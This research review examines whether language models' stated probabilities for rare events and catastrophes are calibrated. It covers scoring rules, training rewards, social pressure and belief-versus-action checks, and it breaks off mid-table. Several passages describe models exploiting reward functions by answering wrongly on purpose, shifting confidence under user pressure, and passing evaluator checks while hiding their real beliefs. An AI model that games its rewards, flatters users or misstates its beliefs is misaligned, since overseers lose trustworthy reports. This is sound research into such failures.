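| | If calibrated | Strategy game, last point | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes above the median estimate | 50% | 56% | 90% |
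| Outcomes above the 90th-percentile estimate | 10% | 39% | 79% |

Results that should have happened 10% of the time happened 39% of the time in the game and 79% of the time with measles. More capable models gave higher upper estimates, which brought them closer to calibration, even though their average scores were worse.

Both can be true because a few huge overestimates can outweigh many underestimates. A 90th-percentile estimate receives a penalty of 0.9 points for each case it is below the outcome and 0.1 points for each case it is above. If there are 2,000 cases, an estimate of 1,000 receives a penalty of 900 points and an estimate of 100,000 receives 9,800. In the measles data, three Mistral models had average CRPS errors of roughly 400 cases at 16 weeks, while a few other models had average errors above 100,000.

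We can learn little from these results about one-off catastrophes. The highest percentile the models gave was the 90th, so the data don't test probabilities as low as 2% or 0.1%. There are also no past figures to extrapolate from when a catastrophe has never happened. Whether a high upper estimate exaggerates the danger depends on what is being forecast. It does in an epidemic, but in a housing boom it means expecting prices to keep rising when the real danger is a crash.

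### Do models hedge toward 50%?

If a model pulls its probabilities toward 50%, events to which it gives a 2% chance should happen less than 2% of the time. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found apparent signs of hedging in Prophet Arena, a test that uses live questions from Kalshi. They gave every model the same news and market prices, then compared its forecasts with the prices. Most models followed the prices fairly closely but gave lower probabilities than the market to events that went on to happen. The small model Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an extreme probability, even when the market price was close to 0% or 100%.

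However, this comparison included only events that happened, which makes a cautious forecaster look worse than it is. Suppose half of all events have a 90% chance and the other half have a 10% chance. Market prices match these chances, while a model's forecast is always 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But among the events that happen, the average market price is 82%, compared with the model's 50%, so the model looks much too cautious. Prophet Arena's models had seen the prices, which weakens this explanation, but the comparison still leaves out the unlikely events that did not happen, which are needed to tell whether models overstate small probabilities.

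The overall results also suggest that some of the models' caution was justified. Across 1,367 events, Yang and colleagues found that the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5 and 6.0 for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 6.9 for the market prices. If the models had just taken accurate prices and pulled them toward 50%, they would have been less well calibrated than the market.

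Other tests do not show a consistent bias. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) asked six models about 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them news or prices. It describes the Claude models' forecasts as hedged, but a forecaster who knows only the wording of a question has good reason to stay near the average. The same paper cites a test by Lukas Nel on 300 Kalshi questions, in which leading models were overconfident, which is the opposite of compression. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared the average forecasts of seven models with the results of 104 soccer matches. The models gave draws a 24.7% chance on average, and 27.9% of matches ended in a draw, a difference that chance could easily produce. Forecasts of home and away wins showed no consistent bias either.

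A more direct test for hedging is to push forecasts away from 50% and see whether their scores improve. Alur and colleagues did this by multiplying the log-odds of language models' forecasts by √3 (about 1.73), and the scores improved. Human superforecasters' forecasts on the same questions would have benefited from almost the same multiplier, 1.72, so the pattern was not unique to language models.

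A year later, Yuan and colleagues, including Alur, applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1's forecasts for 1,587 questions. It made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether a difference that small could be due to chance. The result is still surprising because their prompt told the model that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging.

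The two results may differ because the earlier system combined several independent runs, while the later test adjusted single forecasts. Averaging pulls extreme forecasts toward the middle, so moving the average back toward the extremes can help. A single forecast contains more random error, which the same adjustment magnifies. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score by 6.6% just by averaging ten runs, which implies that GPT-5.1's answers to the same question typically varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

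Neither result shows what to do with a forecast of 2%, because whether a multiplier appears to work depends mostly on forecasts nearer 50%. The √3 multiplier turns 2% into 0.12%, but if 2% is correct, this worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00035. Turning a correct 30% into 19% worsens it by 36 times as much.

### What the lowest bin can hide

The obvious check is to collect forecasts near 2% and count how often the events happened, but calibration studies often group forecasts into much wider bins. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model they tested, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. The events it rated below 10% therefore almost never happened, but that would be true whether their real chance was 2% or 0.1%.

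A wide bin can completely hide large errors. Suppose a bin contains 1,000 forecasts of 2% and 1,000 forecasts of 8% from the same model. One event in the first group happens, and 99 in the second. The 2% forecasts are too high by a factor of 20, but the average forecast and the share of events that happened are both 5%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

The average calibration gap is no more helpful. A model that says 2% for events with a 0.1% chance has a gap of only 1.9 percentage points, less than half of GPT-5's overall gap. It could make this mistake every time and still have a smaller average gap than any of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight.

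For everyday events, a narrower bin would show whether forecasts of 2% are far too high with fairly little data. Among 300 independent events forecast at 2%, about six should happen if the forecasts are right, and probably none if the true chance is 0.1%. Two or more would happen 98% of the time in the first case and only 4% of the time in the second. *LLM-SoccerArena* has too few soccer results for this test. It divides 416 average forecasts into five groups, so even if every forecast in the lowest group were 2%, only one or two of the forecast results should happen if the forecasts are calibrated.

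Prophet Arena is more promising because its events contain 72,136 separate yes-or-no markets. A championship, for example, can include dozens of teams, most of them unlikely to win. Outcomes within an event are related, so they provide less information than the same number of independent outcomes, but there should still be plenty of forecasts between 1% and 3%. However, about three quarters of the events are sports. A model that is well calibrated on unlikely champions can handle small probabilities, but it may handle them differently when the subject is a catastrophe.

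### Changing the wording or the stakes

The public gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when a survey asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and listed rare events. Language models are easier to test for such effects because a researcher can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers.

Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduced this to about 11 points, so much of the inconsistency was random, but probably not all of it. These figures cover ordinary questions of every difficulty, and the errors may be smaller for clearly unlikely events. Still, a model that gives a catastrophe a 2% chance might not put the chance of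 avoiding it at 98%.

Models also interpret probability words differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models assigned to 11 expressions with those people gave in earlier studies. Models gave higher numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable", but also for "likely" and "probable", so the difference was a general upward shift rather than compression toward the middle. The shift seemed slightly larger for the negative words, but the evidence for that was weak. The prompt allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so no model could answer 0.1%.

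The severity of an outcome might also change the number a model gives or the words it uses. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) comes close to testing this. Nine models received sets of probabilities and chose a phrase to describe them, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same probabilities appeared in six settings, including floods, cancer, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights. The stakes had no consistent effect on how well the models did, and GPT-5.4 hardly changed its answers between settings.

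But the main score measured only whether a model used stronger phrases for higher probabilities, so a model that described every flood risk one step too strongly could still score well. The experiment also included no probabilities below 5%, and the models described numbers they were given, so the results do not show whether severity affects a model's own forecasts. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability at all when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If models decline to answer some questions about catastrophes, the remaining answers may not be typical.

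The same concerns apply to the forecasts of an AI catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from AI models. To measure how much those forecasts depend on how the question is asked, researchers could ask each model many times for a percentage, for "1 in X", and for the probability that no catastrophe happens. If the answers imply very different odds, at most one version can match the model's belief.

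Severity needs a different test, because changing the consequences of an AI catastrophe usually changes the event too. A researcher could describe a valve with a known maintenance history and ask for the chance that it fails within a year. In one version, the valve is at an empty test site, and in the other, its failure would release poison gas over a city. The prompt would have to state that the valve, its use and its maintenance are identical, since a model could otherwise assume that engineers take more care near a city. If the model then gave 0.1% for the test site and 2% for the city, across enough runs to rule out chance, the difference would have to come from the consequences, not the evidence about the valve.

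## Do training rewards change the probabilities a model states?

Developers train a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This reward shapes how the model reports probabilities from then on. A user's promise of a million coins for accurate forecasts may also influence the answer, as any other wording in the prompt might, but it doesn't change the parameters, and nobody pays the promised reward.

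### How a reward shapes a forecast

One common training method has the model answer the same question several times, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose half of a model's forecasts for some disaster are 0.1% and the other half are 2%. Under a Brier reward, 0.1% scores better by 0.0004 if nothing happens, and 2% scores better by 0.0376 if the disaster happens. One disaster therefore raises the forecasts about as much as 94 uneventful questions lower them. On balance, training shifts the model toward 0.1% if such disasters happen less than about 1% of the time.

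This works only if the training questions include enough disasters that happened. With 500 questions about independent events that each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none happens, in which case forecasting zero for every event earns the highest reward. After training, the model's answers no longer earn rewards. Its answer about a catastrophe depends on what it learned in training, which it may have learned from very different questions.

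Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much randomness in single outcomes interferes with training. A small model solved arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no with that chance, and rewarded the model according to the draw. The model did almost as well in one run as if it had trained on the correct answers, but in another run with different draws, its results were closer to those of a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

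Levy then used Polymarket prices instead of outcomes as the training target for real events. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained on them also learns their biases. If contracts priced at 2% pay off only 0.8% to 1.6% of the time, as the market data suggest, the reward still favors saying 2%.

### One model, five scoring rules

All proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, so in theory it shouldn't matter which one developers use. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B separately with five of them. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²), where *r* is the forecast. The other two were Beta(2,8), which puts the most weight on errors near 12.5%, and Beta(8,8), which puts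 the most weight on errors near 50%.

The training data were 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. The model read summaries of news published before the forecast date. The versions differed only in their reward, and each trained for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight forecasts per question. Each version then made five forecasts on each of 965 new questions.

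| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 9.5 points |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 11.0 points |

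All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would easily explain, but their ranking depended on the random seed and the method of evaluation. Among the five models, the Brier-trained one had the best Brier score and the log-trained one had the best log score. But when Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rewards, changing only the random seed, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 compared with 0.1662). Their average calibration gap was also smaller (4.3 points compared with 6.6), although the worst log run did worse than the best Brier run. With one forecast per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) came first on all three measures in the table.

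The models' answers also averaged from 363 tokens (words or pieces of words) under the spherical reward to 2,692 under Beta(8,8). Some of the other differences between the models may therefore come from how much reasoning they wrote out.

The researchers also used a statistical model to split each improvement into three parts. *Bias* is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, *information* is variation in the forecasts that helps predict outcomes, and *noise* is variation that does not. The table shows how much each part improved the score, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means that the part made the score worse.

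| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the net improvement under every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. Since only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, the models may mostly have learned that events in such questions usually don't happen. A model could lower its probabilities for that reason without judging the evidence any better. A gain in information is stronger evidence of better judgment, because a model couldn't get it by applying a fixed conversion to its old probabilities. The Brier reward's advantage on information and the log reward's advantage on noise were both consistent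 across the three seeds.

The experiment provides very little evidence about rare events, because 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. Stating 2% for events with a 0.1% chance worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, much less than the 0.0047 difference between two Brier-trained models that differed only in their random seed. Even the Beta(2,8) scoring rule, which emphasizes low probabilities, puts less weight than the Brier score on errors at probabilities below about 1.5% when both rules have the same total weight.

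### When a floor makes zero the best forecast

The log score gives an infinite penalty for ruling out something that then happens, and training cannot use an infinite penalty. Turtel and colleagues avoided it by clipping every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring. Forecasts of 0.1%, 0.001% and zero therefore earned the same reward, so the reward did not train the model to distinguish between them.

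Another solution is to put a floor only under the probability of the outcome that occurred. This looks almost the same, but it actively rewards forecasts of zero, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, point out. With a floor of 0.1%, a forecast *r* scores

ln(max(*r*, 0.001)) if the event happens

ln(1 − *r*) if it does not

Every forecast from zero to 0.1% scores −6.91 if the event happens. If it doesn't, a forecast of zero scores 0 and a forecast of 0.1% scores −0.001. Lowering the forecast from 0.1% to zero therefore never reduces the score, and raises it slightly if the event doesn't happen.

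Ye and colleagues prove that zero beats an honest forecast whenever the true probability *p* is below the floor. The same formula shows that the problem extends somewhat above it. Zero has the better expected score when

*p* × ln(0.001) > *p* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, the last term is close to −*p*. Dividing by *p* and rearranging gives ln(*p*/0.001) < 1, so stating zero scores better when *p* is below about 0.001 × 2.718, or 0.27%.

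| True probability | Expected score for an honest forecast | Expected score for zero | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.0079 | −0.0069 | Zero |
| 0.2% | −0.0144 | −0.0138 | Zero |
| 0.3% | −0.0204 | −0.0207 | Honest |
| 2% | −0.0980 | −0.1382 | Honest |

A model that learned this reward perfectly would say 0.3% when it believed 0.3%, but zero when it believed 0.25%. The 0.25% could not be recovered from the report, because every belief below a cutoff of about 2.7 times the floor produces the same answer. Lowering the floor lowers the cutoff but does not remove it. Ye and colleagues used the floored log score only in a side experiment. Their main training used the Brier score, which needs no floor.

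### How standardizing rewards creates overconfidence

A proper score can also fail because of how the training program processes it. The standard version of a popular method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example with forecasts of 0.1% and 2%, a disaster should move the forecasts 94 times as strongly as an uneventful question, but dividing by the standard deviation makes both move them equally. Uneventful questions are far more common, so they push the forecasts toward zero.

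Ye and colleagues derive the probability toward which this version pushes the model when the groups are large. That probability depends on how much the scores vary under each outcome. If a model's forecasts vary slightly around a correct 2%, their formula implies that a Brier reward will push the forecasts toward about 0.04%, and this target falls as the forecasts fall.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overconfidence in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. With the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly zero or one. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the response from the model trained with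 the standard method described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a probability of 0.000.

Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison with a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened the probabilities under both Brier and log rewards, but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was correct. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. A model that states 0.1% might therefore have said 2% after better training, the reverse of the running example.

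When they left out the division, training clearly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities. Given the same news articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. The articles that the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. (These Brier scores add up the errors for every possible answer, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

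### Rewarding correct answers as well as honest confidence

Developers often reward a model only for answering correctly. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the confidence that the model states has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score for that confidence:

reward = 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct

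reward = −*q*² if it is wrong

Here *q* is the model's stated confidence in its own answer. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Scoring a model's stated confidence can reward it for answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns −0.25 on average. Adding 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive under the Brier score but not under the log score, where a model would still score higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

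In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which combinations are safe and show that, in practice, models exploit unsafe ones on some questions. They also show that a safe reward can penalize errors in one direction more than the other. Under one of their rewards, a model with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.055 by saying 70% but only 0.032 by saying 30%. Saying 50% is still optimal, but in their experiments, models trained with such rewards tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. If a model answers that a catastrophe will not happen, underconfidence in that answer means overstating the probability of catastrophe.

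Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. When they rewarded only correctness, the average calibration gap was 37 points. Adding the Brier term reduced the gap to 3 points and barely changed accuracy, which was 62.1% with the term and 63.0% without it. On six other sets of questions, the term reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, which is still large, so calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others.

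### Training on human approval

Nobody can reward a model for an accurate forecast about 2050 until the outcome is known, but people can rate the answer today. Developers commonly collect human ratings, train a *reward model* to predict them, and then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A stated probability could therefore receive a higher reward because it sounds responsible, matches the user's view or makes the answer more dramatic.

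A very small effect of this kind could matter. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a model that gets more freedom to act without supervision when it reports higher confidence. They prove that a proper score stops being proper when a bonus also depends on the report. The same mathematics applies to ratings. Suppose a reward subtracts the Brier score and adds *a* × *r*, where *r* is the stated probability and *a* measures how much raters prefer higher numbers. The best report is then

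*r* = *p* + *a*/2

If *a* is 0.038, a model that believes 0.1% gets the highest expected reward by saying 2%. The extra approval for saying 2% instead of 0.1% is only 0.0007, on a scale where the largest Brier penalty is 1. If the preference were equally strong but for reassuring numbers, a model that believes 2% would get the highest expected reward by saying 0.1%.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes research by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, who found that standard reward models gave higher ratings to answers that expressed high confidence. The paper trains models with a log-based reward to counter overconfidence. Greater confidence would lower a model's stated probability of catastrophe if its answer was that the world will be fine, and raise it if its answer was a warning.

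Researchers can still only guess whether approval training has changed models' catastrophe estimates, and in which direction. The obvious test is to ask a model the same questions just before and just after approval training. The Llama comparison of epidemic forecasts did not isolate that stage of training.

### Evidence on social pressure

There is direct evidence that pressure from a user can change a model's stated confidence. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave models puzzles with two possible answers and enough information to calculate the correct probability of each. They then added a user's disagreement, with or without real evidence. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pressure without evidence reversed 77% of answers and shifted stated confidence by an average of 14 percentage points. Changing the writing style or the user's prestige reversed no answers and shifted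 confidence by 2 or 3 points.

When the evidence changed, the model reversed its answer 98% of the time, and its confidence ended up about 2 points from the correct value. But it also reversed 54% of its answers when a user disagreed, even though it had been told that the user was no more reliable than chance. Poor handling of evidence therefore doesn't fully explain these reversals.

Yang and Yeung argue that pressure distorts the model's report but leaves its belief intact, because they were able to restore the original answer by copying in some of the model's internal activity from a run without pressure. But the model gave the original answer in that run, so copying its activity would work even if pressure had changed the belief. Testing belief in the sense used here would require checking whether the model also acted on its new answer.

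Outside such puzzles, it is harder to tell pressure from evidence, because a user's opinion may contain useful information. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by attributing the same prediction either to the user or to an unnamed third party. They asked models for probabilities about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behavior was acceptable in a given culture. They found robust evidence that the answers shifted further toward the prediction when it was attributed to the user. Some of that extra shift could be reasonable if users tend to know more about their own situation than strangers do, but the prompts gave no particular reason to think so.

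*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports that training with a reward designed to separate resistance to pressure from response to evidence made five models 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer suggested by the user. It reduced backing down after a follow-up challenge by only 0 to 4 points. Yang and Yeung found that training a model only to resist pressure almost eliminated its response to real evidence, so a model trained that way might keep giving a 0.1% probability of catastrophe after a genuine warning.

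None of these experiments included questions about catastrophes, and their results don't translate easily to small probabilities. A 14-point increase is modest for a model that starts at 70%, but it would raise a forecast of 0.1% to 14.1%, which is 141 times as high. A direct test would be to have a user tell the model, without giving reasons, that a catastrophe is very likely or that its probability is negligible, and then ask the model for the probability.

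### Play money in a prompt

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether promising a model imaginary money improves its forecasts. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted which answers were correct. In nine runs they only made predictions, and in another nine they also bet between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and were prompted to finish with as many as possible. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions.

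Accuracy was 81.5% with the coins and 79.1% without them, but with only nine runs per condition, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). The betting models improved more over four rounds of questions, by 12.0 percentage points compared with 2.9 (*p* = 0.011), partly because they started lower. They were 4.1 points less accurate than the other models in the first round and 4.9 points more accurate in the last. All of the improvement happened within a conversation, as the models read the results of earlier rounds, and their parameters never changed.

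The size of the bets was more informative.

| Coins bet | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The models clearly bet more on predictions that were more likely to be right. But Todasco didn't ask the other group for probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether betting reveals more than asking a model how confident it is. It also doesn't show that the models valued the coins. They may have treated the bet as another way to express confidence, like a rating from 1 to 10.

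Bets at even odds also reveal almost nothing about small probabilities. A model that maximizes its expected coins should bet against a catastrophe whether it believes the chance is 0.1% or 2%, since either belief implies at least a 98% chance of winning. Odds of 99 to 1 would separate the two beliefs, because a bet on the catastrophe that wins 99 coins for every coin staked is worth taking at 2% but not at 0.1%.

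## Can a model's choices separate what it believes from what it wants?

A language model that reports a 2% chance of a catastrophe may still act as if the chance were 0.1%. Comparing its reports with its choices should reveal the difference, but its choices also depend on how much weight it gives each kind of mistake. Some researchers therefore assume nothing about the model's preferences, while others tell the model what weights to use or estimate them from its decisions.

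### Does the decision reveal anything the report left out?

Yamin and colleagues gave four models descriptions of patients. In one conversation, the researchers asked a model for the probability of a disease. In another, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. They kept the conversations separate because a model that has just written "10%" might pick an action to match.

The first is whether the decision helps predict who has the disease once the report is known. If the report contains everything the model knows about the disease, then

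P(disease | report, decision) = P(disease | report)

Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 valves a 2% chance of failing and recommends replacing 200 of them. Nobody replaces any, and 22 of those 200 fail, compared with 18 of the other 1,800. The reports are calibrated, since 40 failures in 2,000 is 2%. But the valves it recommended replacing failed at a rate of 11%, so the model acted on information it left out of its reports.

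The second check is whether the model's choices change with the probabilities it states. As its stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward actions that work out better if the patient is ill. It is necessary because a model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass the first check.

Researchers can run both checks without knowing how bad the model considers each mistake. It considers a given mistake equally bad for every patient, so two patients with the same probability of disease should get the same treatment, apart from random variation. Among patients for whom the model reports the same probability, its decision should therefore be unrelated to whether a patient is actually ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both checks exactly when its behavior could come from an approximately rational agent that believes the probabilities it reports.

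The argument assumes that preferences depend only on the action and the disease. If a model prefers to treat older patients for some other reason, and older patients are more often ill, its decisions will predict disease even if its reports are honest. Yamin and colleagues count this preference as part of the model's belief, because they cannot distinguish the two from outputs alone.

They tested the models on heart disease, diabetes, infant fever and infant crying, with 200 cases each. The table shows how much the decision improved predictions of disease, averaged over the four tasks.

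| Model | Reduction in prediction error (95% interval) | Tasks where choices clearly moved with reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) | 2 of 4 |

A separate statistical test found some unreported information in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the reports did not remove it. The amount was small for the stronger models. The task mattered about as much as the model, with an average reduction of 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. Only Llama clearly failed the second check, and only on fever.

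The first check needs known outcomes, which nobody has for a catastrophe by 2050, and it needs thousands of them if the event is rare.

A model that distorts its reports and its actions in the same way can also pass. If it always reports 2% and always chooses as an agent that believes 2% would, comparing its reports with its choices won't reveal a private estimate of 0.1%. If belief is whatever best explains an agent's actions, this model does believe 2% as far as those choices go, but it might act on 0.1% in a situation that nobody tested.

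*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that gives the answers it predicts its evaluators would accept will match an honest agent on every question the evaluators can check. The two may differ on questions the evaluators cannot check, such as the probability of extinction. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it.

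The running example shows a more basic gap in the checks. Suppose a model believes the probability is 0.1% and acts on that belief, but reports 2% because it compresses its log-odds. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, and higher beliefs still produce higher reports. The decision therefore adds no information beyond the report, and choices rise with reports, so the model passes both checks despite overstating the odds by a factor of 20. The checks miss this error because they assume nothing about preferences, so they can't rule out that a model that reports 2% and ignores the danger might care less about the outcome.

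### Reading a belief from yes-or-no choices

One remedy is to tell the model what each mistake costs. An agent that wants to minimize its average cost should act against a danger when

probability > cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a model loses 1 point for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, it should act when the probability of the event is above 10%. If it loses 5 points for either, it should act above 50%. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models to decide at nine such thresholds, from 10% to 90%. A model that acts at 10%, 20% and 30% but not at 40% or above is acting on a belief between 30% and 40%. If it acts at 10% and 30% but not at 20%, no single belief explains its choices.

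Each question showed the model a table of past cases and asked about a new one, whose true probability ranged from 2% to 98%. The cases had up to five yes-or-no features, and more features made the problem harder. The results table shows how often the nine decisions were consistent with a single switch.

| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
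| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

When a model's choices switched only once, the switch point was close to its stated probability for the first three models and less close for Llama and Qwen.

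Sun and colleagues knew the true probabilities, so they could also separate the losses each model incurred from wrong beliefs from those it incurred by misapplying the costs. Suppose the true chance is 15% and the model should act only above 20%. A model that estimates 25% and acts has a wrong belief, while one that estimates 15% and acts anyway has the right belief but misapplies the costs. With three features and no reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost about three times as much from misapplied costs as from wrong beliefs. Medium reasoning eliminated the losses from misapplied costs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's decisions were consistent with the probability only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers supplied it. An observer could easily mistake such errors for an unusual preference.

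Training can also make a model's stated probabilities more accurate without improving its decisions much. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast hail. Rewarding only accurate probabilities cut the loss from wrong beliefs by 12.5% of the largest possible loss, but cut the total loss by only 2.4% when the model made its decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding only good decisions cut the total loss by 18.4% and the loss from wrong beliefs by 2.0%. Training with a Brier reward may therefore correct the probability a model states while its decisions still follow a different one. When the stated probability was kept in the conversation, rewarding only accurate probabilities cut the total loss by 11.1%.

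These nine thresholds are too high for the running example, because a model would decline to act at every one of them whether it believed the probability was 0.1% or 2%. Lower thresholds require making a failure to act when needed much worse than acting needlessly.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Act above | Choice if it believes 0.1% | Choice if it believes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
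| 99 | 1% | Do nothing | Act |
| 499 | 0.2% | Do nothing | Act |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | Act | Act |

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used 16 prompts per case and looked for one number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, that would predict all 16 answers. The cases involved kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them. Some prompts set a probability threshold for acting, as low as 5%, and each threshold was presented in three equivalent ways. One prompt told the model to act above that probability, another stated the penalty for each mistake, and a third offered a bet. The remaining prompts asked three other kinds of question.

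The method worked well for the most capable models. A belief estimated from some of a model's answers, when used to predict the rest, ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher probability to bet than to act under the other two instructions. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this difference. The strongest models showed little of it.

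Comparing the three presentations could help separate a model's preferences from distortion in its reports. A dislike of betting should affect only the bets. But if a model compresses its reported probabilities with a slope of 0.56 and acts on what it really believes, all three thresholds should shift together. If it were told to act above 5%, it would start acting when its stated probability reached 16%.

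When a model reports a probability in one conversation and makes a decision in another, it may reason its way to a different belief in each. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A gap between one report and one decision is therefore weak evidence that the report is distorted, and researchers need to repeat both questions many times.

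### Do models use the costs they are given?

The switch-point method works only if the model adopts the stated penalties. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same four models and kinds of medical task. They estimated which penalties for a missed disease, a false diagnosis and a deferral best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities. They also asked each model which penalties it used. The table shows how often a model's decision matched the best decision under each set of penalties.

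| Model | Costs the model said it used | Costs estimated from its decisions | Costs estimated when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
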